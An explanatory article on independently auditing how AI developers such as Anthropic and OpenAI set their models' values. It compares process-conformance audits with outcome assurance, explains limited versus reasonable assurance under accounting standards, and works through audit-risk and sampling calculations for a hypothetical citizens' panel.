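# Auditing How AI Values Are Set: Certifying the Procedure or Certifying the Result

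## What is being audited when someone checks how an AI's values were set?

In an audit of AI value-setting, someone independent of the developer examines how the company decided what values its AI model should have. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write down how they want the models to behave and then train them on what they wrote. AI systems help by commenting on drafts, writing passages, and producing many of the examples from which later models learn. People who have to rely on the finished model may therefore want an outsider to confirm that the company followed its stated procedure. They may also want assurance that the AI systems that helped did not improperly influence the values. Auditors have long checked whether companies followed their own procedures, but it is much less clear whether anyone could honestly certify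 where a set of values came from.

### Value documents

A value document is a developer's written statement of the values and behaviour it wants from its AI. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026), Joe Carlsmith minimally defines an AI constitution as "a description of the intended values and behavior for ...". Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which published a constitution for its AI, Claude, in January 2026, and he is one of that document's two lead authors. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its counterpart the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for model behaviour, covering how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely. Carlsmith thinks the choice between the words "constitution" and "spec" should not matter.

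The two documents differ in style, which matters to anyone who wants to check them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) prefers cultivating judgement to laying down strict rules. It concedes that rules make violations easier to identify, and that relying on judgement makes the result somewhat less predictable and harder for outsiders to evaluate. A passage that asks a model to be "ethical" leaves a lot to interpretation.

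Neither document describes what the models do. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals, and CNA reports that OpenAI has admitted something similar about its current models and the latest Model Spec. An auditor who certifies something about "the values" therefore has to specify whether that means the values written in the document or the values in the trained model.

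### Four stages, and where AI enters each

The value-setting procedure is the set of prescribed steps a developer follows to propose, draft and approve a value document and then use it in training. It can be divided into four stages: gathering input, drafting, approval and training. AI can be involved in each stage, though in different ways.

Developers already gather input from outsiders. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec, found broad agreement, and changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude while writing Claude's constitution.

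AI's earliest influence on a revision can come before the company consults anyone. People who use a chatbot daily may pick up some of its way of framing moral questions, which the chatbot learned in part from an earlier version of the document being revised. A blog post shows AI influencing a reader's commentary in a small way. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and noticed that OpenAI had moved a principle on controlling side effects down to the level that users can override. He reports the opinion of Opus, one of Anthropic's Claude models, that the move changes nothing functional. He disliked the change anyway, so the model hardly settled his view. Still, OpenAI invites the public to comment on the Spec, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), and a comment from someone who has consulted a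 model may reflect some of that model's interpretation.

The other route at this stage is summarising. A developer that receives thousands of comments will be tempted to have a language model sort and condense them. Condensing them means choosing which comments make the same point, whose wording represents the group, and which points are too rare to keep. People who read only the summary do not see those choices.

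The drafting of the constitution is unusually well documented. Its author line names five people, then "several Claude models", then many other contributors. According to the acknowledgements, Amanda Askell wrote most of the text and led it through several rounds of revision, Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, and Chris Olah drafted much of the material on the model's nature and psychology. The Claude models gave feedback on drafts, and "in many cases they provided first-draft text for the authors above".

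Claude's influence on the text is hard to judge because Askell and colleagues do not identify the passages it drafted or estimate how much of its wording survived. That influence may have been small if the human authors knew what they wanted, used Claude to get words on the page, and rewrote freely. But a first draft also supplies the structure and examples that an editor reacts to, and a consideration it leaves out may never occur to anyone later. Comparing the first draft with the final text would show which sentences changed, but not what the authors would have written without Claude's draft. Anthropic did not write the acknowledgements to establish how much Claude influenced the text, and they do not contain enough detail to do so.

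**Approval.** The acknowledgements credit writers, reviewers and the people who made publication possible. They do not name anyone as having formally approved the text or describe a procedure the authors had to follow. The developer decides who approves the text. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that AI constitutions, unlike legal ones, do not come from a democratic process that signals the consent of the governed.

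AI could influence approval if the approvers read a model's summary instead of the draft, or if they ask a model whether the draft is good. People have proposed the second. In *My recent visit to Anthropic* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen describes a two-day session in which a small invited group advised on rewriting the constitution. He suggested, among other things, that Anthropic consider how a panel of diverse AIs, working from different prompts, could help with evaluation.

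**Training.** AI does the most at this stage. The general method goes back to what Anthropic calls Constitutional AI. Fortune (2026) explains that the model uses the written principles to critique and revise its own responses, so the developer does not depend on human feedback alone. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review's online edition, says that with the earlier and shorter constitution, automated feedback rewarded outputs that aligned with the text and penalised those that departed from it.

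The 2026 document has a wider use. Anthropic reports that Claude uses it to construct several kinds of synthetic training data:

- material that helps a model learn and understand the constitution;
- conversations in which the constitution might be relevant;
- responses in line with its values;
- rankings of possible responses.

All of these can go into training future versions of Claude, so the model writes much of the training data and also does some of the grading. Taking questions after his talk, Carlsmith said that if a constitution takes effect through the creation of training data, then "ethical" in it means, in one sense, whatever Claude takes the word to mean while generating that data. A board could approve every word of a value document and still leave this part of its meaning to the model. Carlsmith also acknowledged that the training data and some of the techniques are not public,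 so outsiders cannot check this step by reading the constitution.

The stages also form a loop. Anthropic has trained Claude models on constitutional principles since 2023. Earlier Claude models commented on the 2026 constitution, and Claude now uses that constitution to produce training data for its successors. A preference introduced in one round could persist into the next without anyone having chosen it. An auditor who starts with the first draft of the newest version would miss whatever earlier training had already put into the drafter.

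### Developments since January 2026

The web version of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* still had the acknowledgement of Claude's first-draft text, unaltered, in June 2026, and the copy of 29 November 2026 still credits several Claude models as contributors. The web version also carries a note that the preface and the acknowledgements are not part of the official constitution. Anthropic could therefore presumably remove the statement about who drafted what without amending the constitution.

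Judging by the session Cowen attended in August, a revision is in preparation, and AI may well do a larger share of the work. Askell and colleagues want more formal mechanisms for eliciting Claude's perspective, and they imagine a future text with "contributions from the very model being trained on the document". Anthropic is therefore openly aiming for some AI influence.

OpenAI's position is harder to establish. On 29 October 2026 it published a revised Model Spec built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae reports that the revision also adds guidance on context and human oversight and removes most of the detailed advice on style. OpenAI says it writes the document and sets the limits within which developers and users direct the model. That settles who has authority over the text, but not whether staff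 used a model to summarise comments or draft passages. Neither Infobae nor CNA reports that OpenAI has disclosed or denied doing so.

OpenAI keeps a public changelog, which gives an auditor a useful but limited start. The entry that Mowshowitz quotes on side effects records that the principle is now at user level, but an auditor can't tell from it who proposed the move or whether a model had any part in it. The revised Spec also contains a warning against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose", but this rule is about how the model should behave and isn't evidence of how OpenAI wrote it.

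A certificate that AI had no influence on Claude's constitution would thus be false by Anthropic's own account. No public evidence supports or contradicts such a certificate for the October Model Spec. It might still be worth certifying the narrower claim that AI had no undue influence, meaning that its effect on the chosen values was no larger than, and no different in kind from, what the agreed rules allow.

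### A citizens' panel and two claims about it

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks a panel of 1,000 citizens to revise its value document. The citizens send in 2,400 comments. An AI tool condenses these into 120 proposals, and the panel votes on them. Staff draft the new text from the results, a board approves it, and the developer trains its next model on it.

The size of the panel is realistic, given OpenAI's survey, and AI has several ways in. Some of the citizens may have talked their views over with the developer's own chatbot before they wrote. The tool decides what reaches the ballot, and a comment that it drops or blurs never gets a vote. Staff may ask a model for a first draft, and a model will probably generate much of the training data. Suppose that the developer's rules permit the condensing tool, require staff to check its output against a sample of the comments, and forbid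 AI drafting. An auditor might then certify either of two claims:

> The developer followed its prescribed procedure in revising this value document.

> The values in the revised document are free of undue AI influence.

An auditor who examines the claim about the procedure is carrying out a process conformance audit. The auditor would check whether all 2,400 comments went into the tool, whether staff drew and checked the sample, whether the vote followed the rules, and whether the board approved the same text that went into training. Assessing the claim about the values would be outcome assurance. For that, the auditor has to judge how the tool and any other AI affected the result, and the developer's files may not contain the answer.

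Accountants call work of this sort an assurance engagement, and any such engagement has the same parts. A responsible party answers for some subject matter. An auditor gathers evidence about that subject matter, measures it against criteria, and reports a conclusion to users who were not in a position to check for themselves. For the citizens' panel the parts look like this:

| Part | Process conformance audit | Outcome assurance |
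|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | The developer | The developer |
| Auditor | An outside firm or body, independent of the developer | The same |
| Users | Panel members, customers, regulators, the public | The same |
| Subject matter | The steps that the developer took | The values in the revised document |
| Criteria | The prescribed procedure | A standard for how much AI influence, and of what kind, is undue |
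| Evidence | Comment files, tool logs, sampling records, vote counts, drafts, board minutes | All of that, plus evidence of what difference AI made |
| Conclusion | Whether the developer followed the procedure | Whether the values are free of undue AI influence |

The two columns differ most in their criteria. A developer can write down a procedure before the panel meets, and the auditor can hold the developer to it. A standard for undue influence has to be set before anyone can measure a document against it, and it must be definite enough that two competent auditors would reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Auditors can also be more or less confident in their conclusion, and accountants call the higher level reasonable assurance and the lower level limited assurance.

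It is also easy to define the subject of the audit too narrowly. Anthropic wrote its constitution for mainline, general-access Claude models, and it has specialised models that do not fully fit the document. It also gives Claude more specific guidelines, which must be consistent with the constitution but involve further choices. If the developer in the example did the same, an auditor could examine every step from the first comment to the board's vote and still miss some of the developer's decisions about what its models should value.

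## What do limited and reasonable assurance promise?

Before work on the citizens' panel starts, the auditor and the developer have to agree whether the report will give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must have high but not absolute confidence, and gives a positive opinion. Limited assurance takes less work and leaves a greater chance of error, and the auditor reports only that nothing has come to light to suggest a problem.

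Both definitions come from *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard for accountants written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It covers assurance on anything other than historical financial information, so it would cover an audit of value-setting. Auditors of company accounts follow the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) *International Standard on Auditing 200* (ISA 200), which requires them to reach reasonable assurance.

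At either level, the auditor wants to know whether the information is free from material misstatement. A misstatement is a difference between what the developer reports and what a proper check against the criteria would show, and it can be an omission. It is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who rely on the information. For example, a developer's statement that it followed its procedure is materially misstated if 600 of the 2,400 comments never reached the condensing tool, but probably not if the tool received one comment twice.

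### The work and the wording

For reasonable assurance, the auditor has to understand the developer's controls, which are the steps in a procedure that should prevent or detect a particular failure. In the panel example, one control is the staff's check of the AI tool's output against a sample of the comments. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the same standard, requires the auditor to evaluate the design of the relevant controls and confirm, by doing more than asking staff, that they exist in practice. An auditor who wants to rely on the staff's check must also test whether it worked. The auditor might repeat the check on some of the same comments, in addition to matching the comment file against the tool's log and recounting the votes.

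An auditor giving limited assurance may do much less. The auditor can rely mainly on questioning staff and on analytical procedures, which compare figures with their expected values. The auditor may not test controls at all, and can use smaller samples and coarser data, such as quarterly totals instead of monthly ones. For the panel, the auditor might interview the staff who ran the check, compare the number of comments received with the number processed, and read a few dozen comments.

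In a limited assurance engagement, an auditor who finds signs of a material misstatement must keep investigating until they can rule it out or confirm it. The work must also raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". Limited assurance can fall anywhere from that minimum to just below reasonable assurance, so readers learn very little from the label alone. The auditor therefore has to summarise the work in the report and state that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given.

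ICAEW, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, explains that practitioners apply the same materiality at both levels of assurance. An auditor giving limited assurance therefore doesn't tolerate larger errors than one giving reasonable assurance, but is more likely to miss a material error.

A reasonable assurance conclusion on the developer's procedure would read roughly like this:

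> In our opinion, the developer followed its prescribed procedure in all material respects.

A limited assurance conclusion on the same procedure would be more guarded:

> Based on the work described above, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer departed from its prescribed procedure in any material respect.

### Why reasonable assurance is not absolute

Auditors test a selection of items, rely on judgement, and must finish within a reasonable time and cost. IFAC also points out that most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. They cannot be certain that management has handed over everything relevant. Fraudsters may forge documents, which auditors are not trained to authenticate, and auditors have no legal power to search the premises. A material error discovered later does not by itself show that the auditor failed to follow the standards.

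These limits matter most for subjects such as fraud by senior managers, collusion, and breaches of the law. Secret AI drafting would be similarly hard to audit. A staff member who broke the rules by pasting a model's paragraph into the revised document has a reason to keep quiet, and the paragraph may look like any other. An auditor could do everything the standard requires, give reasonable assurance that staff followed the drafting rule, and still be wrong.

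### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are materially misstated. In ISAE 3000 the corresponding term is engagement risk. ISA 200 splits audit risk into components and lets auditors relate them mathematically, though it does not prescribe a formula. The usual one is:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

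Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement would arise without any controls. Control risk is the chance that the organisation's controls fail to prevent or catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor also misses it. The auditor can only estimate inherent risk and control risk, but can lower detection risk by doing more work.

Suppose the auditor estimates an 80% inherent risk that the condensing tool mishandles enough comments to matter, and a 50% control risk that the staff's check fails to catch this. There is then a 40% chance that the panel votes on a distorted set of proposals. To keep audit risk down to 5%, the auditor can allow this much detection risk:

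detection risk = 5% ÷ (80% × 50%) = 12.5%

The audit's detection probability, the chance that its procedures would find the problem if it were there, needs to be at least 87.5%.

An auditor who accepts a higher audit risk can do less work. Suppose that "enough to matter" means 48 mishandled comments out of 2,400, or 2%, and that the auditor recognises every mishandled comment in the sample. The table shows how large a random sample must be to have the required chance of containing at least one of the 48.

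| Accepted audit risk | Allowed detection risk | Comments to check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | about 100 |
| 10% | 25% | about 70 |
| 20% | 50% | about 35 |

Raising the accepted audit risk from 5% to 20% cuts the sample by about two-thirds. The risk is 40% before the audit begins, so an auditor who accepted a 40% risk would not have to read any comments and would provide no meaningful assurance.

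These percentages are only illustrative. According to the guidance in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition, the level of assurance is a matter of professional judgement that auditors cannot ordinarily quantify, and the guidance gives no number for either level.

The share of clean opinions that are wrong can be higher than the audit risk. Suppose the accepted audit risk is 5%. In 100 engagements like this one, 40 would involve a distorted set of proposals, and the auditor would catch 35 of those and miss 5. Assuming no false alarms, the auditor would give clean opinions in the 5 missed cases and the 60 sound ones, so 5 of the 65 clean opinions, or 7.7%, would be wrong. With an accepted audit risk of 20%, the auditor would miss 20 distorted cases, and 20 of the 80 clean opinions, or 25%, would be wrong.

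The model is harder to use when nobody can estimate the inherent risk. Financial auditors can draw on a long history of past audits, but no comparable record shows how often AI tools distort public consultations. The auditor still cannot assume there is no risk. Under IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 200* (2023), the Irish audit regulator's version of the standard, a risk of material misstatement exists whenever there is a reasonable possibility that a misstatement will occur and be material. A cautious auditor might set inherent risk at 100%, which would lower the allowed detection risk to 10%.

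The calculation can also understate the risk if both checks share a weakness. If staff used a language model to check their sample and the auditor then used the same model, both might miss the same comments, and the real detection risk could be far above 12.5%.

### Negative wording and negative claims

A limited assurance conclusion is a negative-form conclusion, because the auditor reports what they did not find. It is easy to confuse this with a negative claim, which is a claim that something did not happen or does not exist. The form of the conclusion depends on the level of assurance, while the kind of claim depends on what the auditor is examining. Any combination is possible:

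| | Positive claim | Negative claim |
|---|---|---|
| Positive opinion (reasonable assurance) | In our opinion, the board approved the final text. | In our opinion, the accounts are free from material misstatement. |
| Negative-form conclusion (limited assurance) | Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the board did not approve the final text. | Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that staff used AI to draft the text. |

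Auditors routinely give the opinion in the top right cell, though they usually word it differently, for instance as "a true and fair view". Under ISA 200, they need reasonable assurance that the accounts are free from material misstatement to give that opinion. They are therefore giving a positive opinion that something is absent, and they can support it largely because of the way companies keep their books. So an auditor does not have to settle for limited assurance just because a claim is negative.

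An auditor needs more than slight evidence to certify a negative claim about AI influence, even with the wording "Nothing has come to our attention." Before accepting an engagement at either level, the auditor must expect to obtain the evidence needed to support the conclusion. For limited assurance, the auditor must also expect the result to be meaningful.

Rewording the claim in positive terms, such as "The values reflect only the AI influence that the rules allow", doesn't help either, because the auditor would still have to look for improper influence everywhere it could have entered.

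### Procedures and results at either level

The level of assurance is a separate choice from whether to certify a procedure or a result. An audit of annual accounts gives reasonable assurance on a result. Many listed companies also publish half-year accounts that an auditor has reviewed, and ICAEW gives these reviews as an example of limited assurance.

Coca-Cola's greenhouse gas figures for 2022 are another result on which an outside firm gave limited assurance. In a description quoted by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, the firm said it mainly applied analytical procedures, questioned the people responsible, and learned how the company's data systems produced the figures.

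Auditors can give assurance on procedures in the same way. The guidance to ISAE 3000 includes a sample statement that a company's governance structure conformed with named criteria over a period. An auditor could give reasonable assurance on such a statement after testing the records, or limited assurance after doing less work.

An auditor can give both levels in one report, because ISAE 3000 allows separate conclusions on separate aspects of a subject. For the citizens' panel, the auditor might offer reasonable assurance that the developer followed its procedure and limited assurance that the values are free of undue AI influence. The auditor would still need a workable standard for undue influence, because criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are unsuitable for limited assurance too. Limited assurance might also be too weak. Under the guidance, a wrong conclusion can have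 such serious consequences for users that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful to them.

Limited assurance probably also gives less confidence on a new subject than on half-year accounts. ICAEW explains that an auditor can review half-year accounts mainly through questions and comparisons because they have recently audited the company's books and know its controls. It contrasts this with a carbon footprint that one person has worked out on a spreadsheet, which may have no well-understood trend to compare the figures with. A first audit of value-setting would be closer to the carbon footprint case. An auditor who doesn't know what share of comments a condensing tool normally blurs or drops can't tell from the totals whether the tool being audited dropped too many.

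### Can readers tell the levels apart?

Experiments on how much confidence people take from limited and reasonable assurance have produced mixed results. *Managing Expectations* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that compared how much confidence each level gave MBA students and experienced auditors in a company's sustainability information. Another version of the paper describes a set of experiments in which nonprofessional investors distinguished the two levels but, compared with auditors, did not adjust their confidence enough for limited assurance.

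*Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels* tested whether people can tell limited assurance reports from reasonable assurance reports. Participants saw one kind of report or the other, either with or without statements contrasting the amount of evidence collected and the relative level of assurance. They could not tell the two kinds apart unless the report included those statements, which improved their understanding. This supports the ISAE 3000 rule that a limited assurance report must state that its assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance report, although the statement can't help people who don't read the report.

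*The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments* tested nonprofessional investors, who saw a company's financial and sustainability performance together with assurance reports. The level of assurance affected their investment judgements only when the sustainability assurance report was separate from the financial one. Surprisingly, those judgements were then higher with limited assurance than with reasonable assurance. Perhaps "nothing has come to our attention" sounds like an all-clear to someone who doesn't know the convention, but this is a guess.

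These experiments concern company reporting. People may react differently to a certificate about an AI's values, and there is some reason to expect more confusion. In ICAEW's *Limited vs reasonable assurance*, a contributor named Winrow warns that the gap between what readers expect and what the assurance provides may matter more for sustainability reports than for accounts, because more kinds of people have an interest in the reports. A certificate on a chatbot's values would have a still wider audience, and many of them would see only the developer's announcement that an outside firm had "assured" the values, without the level of assurance or the summary of the work.

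### Practice in 2026

The IAASB's dedicated standard for sustainability reporting, the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000 (ISSA 5000), covers both limited and reasonable assurance. According to the South African Accounting Academy's *IAASB* (2025), IAASB staff issued a separate extract for each level in August 2025, after stakeholders asked for them. Each extract is 193 pages long, so the rules for limited assurance are not much shorter than those for reasonable assurance.

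An earlier European Union law made limited assurance on sustainability reports mandatory. It also provided for the European Commission to adopt standards for the higher level, reasonable assurance, by 1 October 2028, after assessing whether it was feasible for auditors and companies. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (24 February 2026) removes the requirement to adopt those standards. The reason given in its preamble is to avoid raising the cost of assurance for companies.

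Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026) confirms that limited assurance remains mandatory. The Commission now has until 1 July 2027 to adopt a standard for it, nine months later than the previous deadline. Companies had complained about their assurance providers' work, and the preamble attributes the problems partly to the lack of a common standard.

The European Parliament's summary, *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*, gives 18 March 2026 as the directive's date of entry into force and 19 March 2027 as the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The directive narrows the reporting duty to companies with a net turnover above €450 million and more than 1,000 employees on average. According to the preamble, these companies are best able to absorb the costs of reporting, but the EU has dropped its plan for reasonable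 assurance standards even for them. A developer that pays for an audit of its own value-setting would have the same financial reason to choose limited assurance, and the experiments suggest that some readers would trust the resulting certificate too much.

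## How does an audit of the value-setting procedure work?

A process conformance audit checks whether the developer followed its written procedure. Accountants already do much the same for payroll processors and other firms whose customers depend on systems they cannot inspect. The international standard for that work, ISAE 3402, appears in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022). ISAE 3402 covers only controls relevant to customers' financial reporting, so an auditor of value-setting would work under the more general ISAE 3000 and borrow the steps from ISAE 3402.

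### Fixing the procedure as the criterion

The auditor first needs a fixed version of the procedure to audit against. For the citizens' panel, this is a copy dated before the developer invites anyone to join, plus a record of every later change. Otherwise, staff who skipped a step could delete it from the procedure, and the auditor would find nothing wrong. The developer also shouldn't be able to narrow the audit once it has begun. The guidance in ISAE 3402 warns auditors about clients who ask to drop part of the scope because it would probably make the auditor's opinion less favourable.

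The text also has to be specific enough to test. "Staff check the tool's output against a sample of the comments" does not settle how many comments they check, who picks them, or what happens if they find a problem. An auditor would want something closer to this:

A staff member who did not set up the tool compares 150 randomly chosen comments with the proposals the tool filed them under. If more than three do not match, staff condense all 2,400 comments again.

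The developer then states in writing that it followed the procedure, and the auditor tests that statement. The IAASB calls this an attestation engagement. The developer needs its own grounds for the statement, and under ISAE 3402 it cannot treat the audit as a substitute for monitoring its own controls. In the alternative, a direct engagement, the auditor compares what the developer did with the procedure and reports the result.

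### Finding the controls

Next, the auditor works out what could go wrong at each stage and which control should prevent it. A walkthrough, a method from audits of company accounts, is often the best way to do this. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, describes it in *AS 2201*. The auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the accounts, using the same documents and systems as the staff, and asks the staff at each important point what the procedure requires.

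For the panel, the auditor could follow one citizen's comment from the web form into the tool, onto the ballot, through drafting and to the board. The auditor might find that the comment passes through a spreadsheet that is missing from the procedure, where someone removes duplicates by hand. A comment could disappear there, and no control would catch the loss.

Suppose the walkthrough leads to five controls:

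| Control | Evidence | A failure the evidence could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection of members | List of eligible people, log of the draw, invitations, replacements | Staff filled the places of people who declined with volunteers they knew |
| Disclosure of every AI tool | Register of tools, compared with software licences, invoices and network logs | The logs show regular use of a writing assistant that is not on the register |
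| Human comparison of summaries with original comments | The sample, the checker's notes, timestamps | The checker approved 150 comparisons in six minutes |
| Record of who wrote each clause | Drafting log, compared with the document's version history | A finished paragraph appears in a single paste, and the log names no author |
| Board approval before training | Minutes, the hash of the approved file, training records | Training started two days before the vote, or used a later draft |

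A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. If the hash of the text used in training matches the hash of the text the board approved, the two texts are almost certainly identical.

The auditor can skip controls that duplicate others. If the training system cannot start without the hash of the approved text, the auditor gains little by also testing whether someone emailed the engineers a reminder.

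### Could the controls work?

To test a control's design, the auditor asks whether it would achieve its purpose if competent people with the right authority carried it out exactly as written. The comparison rule quoted above fails this test. Suppose again that 48 badly handled comments out of 2,400, or 2%, would be enough to matter. A random sample of 150 would then contain three of them on average. Staff redo the work only if they find more than three, which would happen about one time in three. The rest of the time, a careful checker would record any errors and let the ballot go ahead, as the rule allows. If the rule instead required staff to redo the work after any mismatch, they would do so more than 95% of the time with the same sample size.

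A checker also has to start from the original comments to find any that the tool dropped. A checker who only reads the comments attached to each of the 120 proposals will find misplaced comments but not missing ones.

Disclosure of AI tools is harder to design well. A register that relies on staff to report their own tools works for people who forget and are happy to be reminded, but it does little about someone who knowingly hides AI drafting that is against the rules. Under ISAE 3402, the auditor can take account of other controls with the same purpose, so a weak control doesn't necessarily make the procedure unacceptable. Network logs and the record of who wrote each clause would both help.

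An audit could leave out design and report only whether the controls operated as described. ISAE 3402 does not cover that narrower engagement, but according to its guidance, an auditor can carry it out under ISAE 3000. The result would still be a process conformance audit, and a reader could easily mistake it for one that also covers design. The auditor would give a clean opinion on a comparison rule that misses the problem two times out of three, as long as the rule was applied as described.

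### Are the controls in place?

A procedure can describe a control that nobody ever set up. Asking staff isn't enough to show that the control exists, so under ISAE 3402 the auditor must also watch the system in use and inspect records. For the panel, the auditor would check whether the register of AI tools has any entries, look at a few completed comparison notes, and check that the drafting log is the one the drafters use.

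These checks cover a single point in time. Readers of the audit report need to know whether the auditor also tested what happened over the following months. Accountants have a standard way of marking this difference.

### A date or a period: SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) reports cover a service company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. Businesses often ask for one when choosing a cloud provider. A Type 1 report describes the controls on a specified date, while a Type 2 report covers a period, usually six to twelve months (Wolters Kluwer, 2022). *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report*, a guide from the accounting firm Wolf & Company, explains that Type 1 work concentrates on the controls' design and implementation, and that Type 2 work also tests whether they operated effectively, using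 random samples from the whole period.

*Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a statement on health plans' cybersecurity hosted by the US Department of Labor, lists the contents of a Type 2 report: the company's description of its system, its written assertion about the controls, the auditor's opinion, and a description of the tests with their results. ISAE 3402 divides reports in the same way. It adds that a good design alone gives no assurance that the controls achieved their purpose, because it gives the auditor no evidence of how they operated.

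Suppose the citizens' panel runs from 1 March to 31 August. A Type 1 report dated 1 March could show that the developer had a sound comparison rule, a register of tools and a drafting log on that day. If the only trained checker left in April and nobody replaced her, that report would still be accurate, but a Type 2 report covering the six months should show that the checker was not replaced.

The audit period has to run from the draw for panel members to at least the start of training. If it ends with the board's vote on 20 August, and training begins on 25 August, the auditor never tests whether the developer trained the model on the text the board approved. A type 2 report under ISAE 3402 usually covers at least six months, but the auditor can cover a shorter period and explain why, so a ten-week panel would not be a problem.

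AI developers are already familiar with this kind of work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose security certifications, including SOC 2, but reports little evidence that assurance extends to the companies' governance or to compliance with their own safety frameworks. An audit of the panel would mostly be what the paper calls a governance-level audit, which covers matters such as who may make which decisions and who oversees the decision-makers. The paper considers these audits relatively cheap because the methods already exist and need few specialised technical tools.

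### Did the controls operate throughout the period?

The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control from weakest evidence to strongest: asking, observing, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. To test the comparison of summaries with comments, the auditor could interview the checker, watch her work, read her notes, and repeat some of her comparisons without looking at her answers. Only repeating the comparisons shows whether she recognised bad summaries.

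The number of instances the auditor tests depends on how often the control operates. The draw for members and the board's approval each happen once, so the auditor examines both in full. With 150 comparisons or several hundred edits, a sample may be enough. An audit of last year's panel is no reason to test less this year, and if it found problems, the auditor may have reason to test more.

Auditors can usually do less testing of automated controls, because ordinary software does the same thing every time. Seeing the program work once and knowing that nobody has changed it may be nearly enough. This is not sufficient for a condensing tool built on a language model, which may summarise the same comment differently on two occasions. Its supplier may also replace the model during the consultation. The auditor therefore needs to sample the tool's output from the whole period and check which version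 was running.

Some controls depend on others. The record of who wrote each clause is reliable only if the version history behind it is, so if drafters can edit that history, the auditor has to test who had permission to edit it and whether they did. Other controls leave no evidence to test afterwards. For example, if the rules forbid facilitators to show panel members a chatbot's answers during discussions, the minutes are unlikely to reveal a breach. ISAE 3402 suggests testing such controls at various times while they are operating, so the developer has to appoint the auditor before the panel meets.

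### How many comments does the auditor need to read?

A computer can match all 2,400 comments against the tool's log in seconds, so auditors need to sample only for checks that require a person, such as judging whether the proposal under which the tool filed a comment contains the comment's point. If the procedure requires this for every comment, each comment that fails the check counts as an error.

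If a share p of the comments contain errors, one randomly chosen comment is free of error with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all free of error with probability of about (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants a sample large enough that a clean result would be unlikely if errors were common. For 95% confidence, that probability must be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

With p = 5%, this gives 58.4, so the auditor reads 59 comments. If none contains an error, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, because a rate of 5% or more would produce an error-free sample of 59 at most one time in 20.

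| Error rate to rule out | Errors among 2,400 comments at that rate | Comments to read, if none contains an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 240 | 29 |
| 5% | 120 | 59 |
| 2% | 48 | 149 |
| 1% | 24 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 12 | 598 |

A handy approximation is to divide three by the error rate. Halving the rate roughly doubles the work. An auditor who regards 2% as material needs 149 comments, since a clean sample of 59 is no evidence against 48 errors at this level of confidence. (The audit risk calculation for the same 2% needed only about 100 because it accepted a 12.5% chance of missing the problem.)

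Auditors of company accounts use almost the same figure. Under *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items can conclude that the risk of the true rate being above 5% is acceptably low. Two or more deviations would be too many to conclude this. Even one deviation in a sample of 59 means the auditor can rule out only rates above about 8%. To allow for one deviation and still rule out rates above 5%, the auditor would have had to plan a sample of 93.

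The number of comments in the file hardly matters unless the file is very small. The formula assumes an unlimited number and gives a sample of 299 to rule out a 1% error rate, while the exact figure for 2,400 comments is about 280. A sample of 59 would work equally well for 240,000 comments. But ruling out rare errors requires a much larger sample. The auditor would have to read 2,280 of the 2,400 comments to have a 95% chance of finding a single badly handled one. If that comment was the only one to raise an important objection, the sample of 59 would probably miss it.

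None of this applies to comments that never reached the file. If the web form failed for an afternoon and lost 300 submissions, the auditor could read all 2,400 surviving comments and find every one in order. A random sample represents only the list the auditor draws it from, so the auditor has to use evidence from outside the list to test whether it is complete. The auditor could compare the list with the web server's count of submissions, or ask a random group of panel members what they sent and when. The auditor could also submit a few test comments during the consultation and check whether they arrive.

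### Judging exceptions and reaching a conclusion

Auditors call each departure from a prescribed control a deviation. If the notes on a sampled comparison are missing and the auditor can't test the comparison another way, it ordinarily counts as a deviation too, so a developer generally can't lower its deviation count by losing the records of its mistakes.

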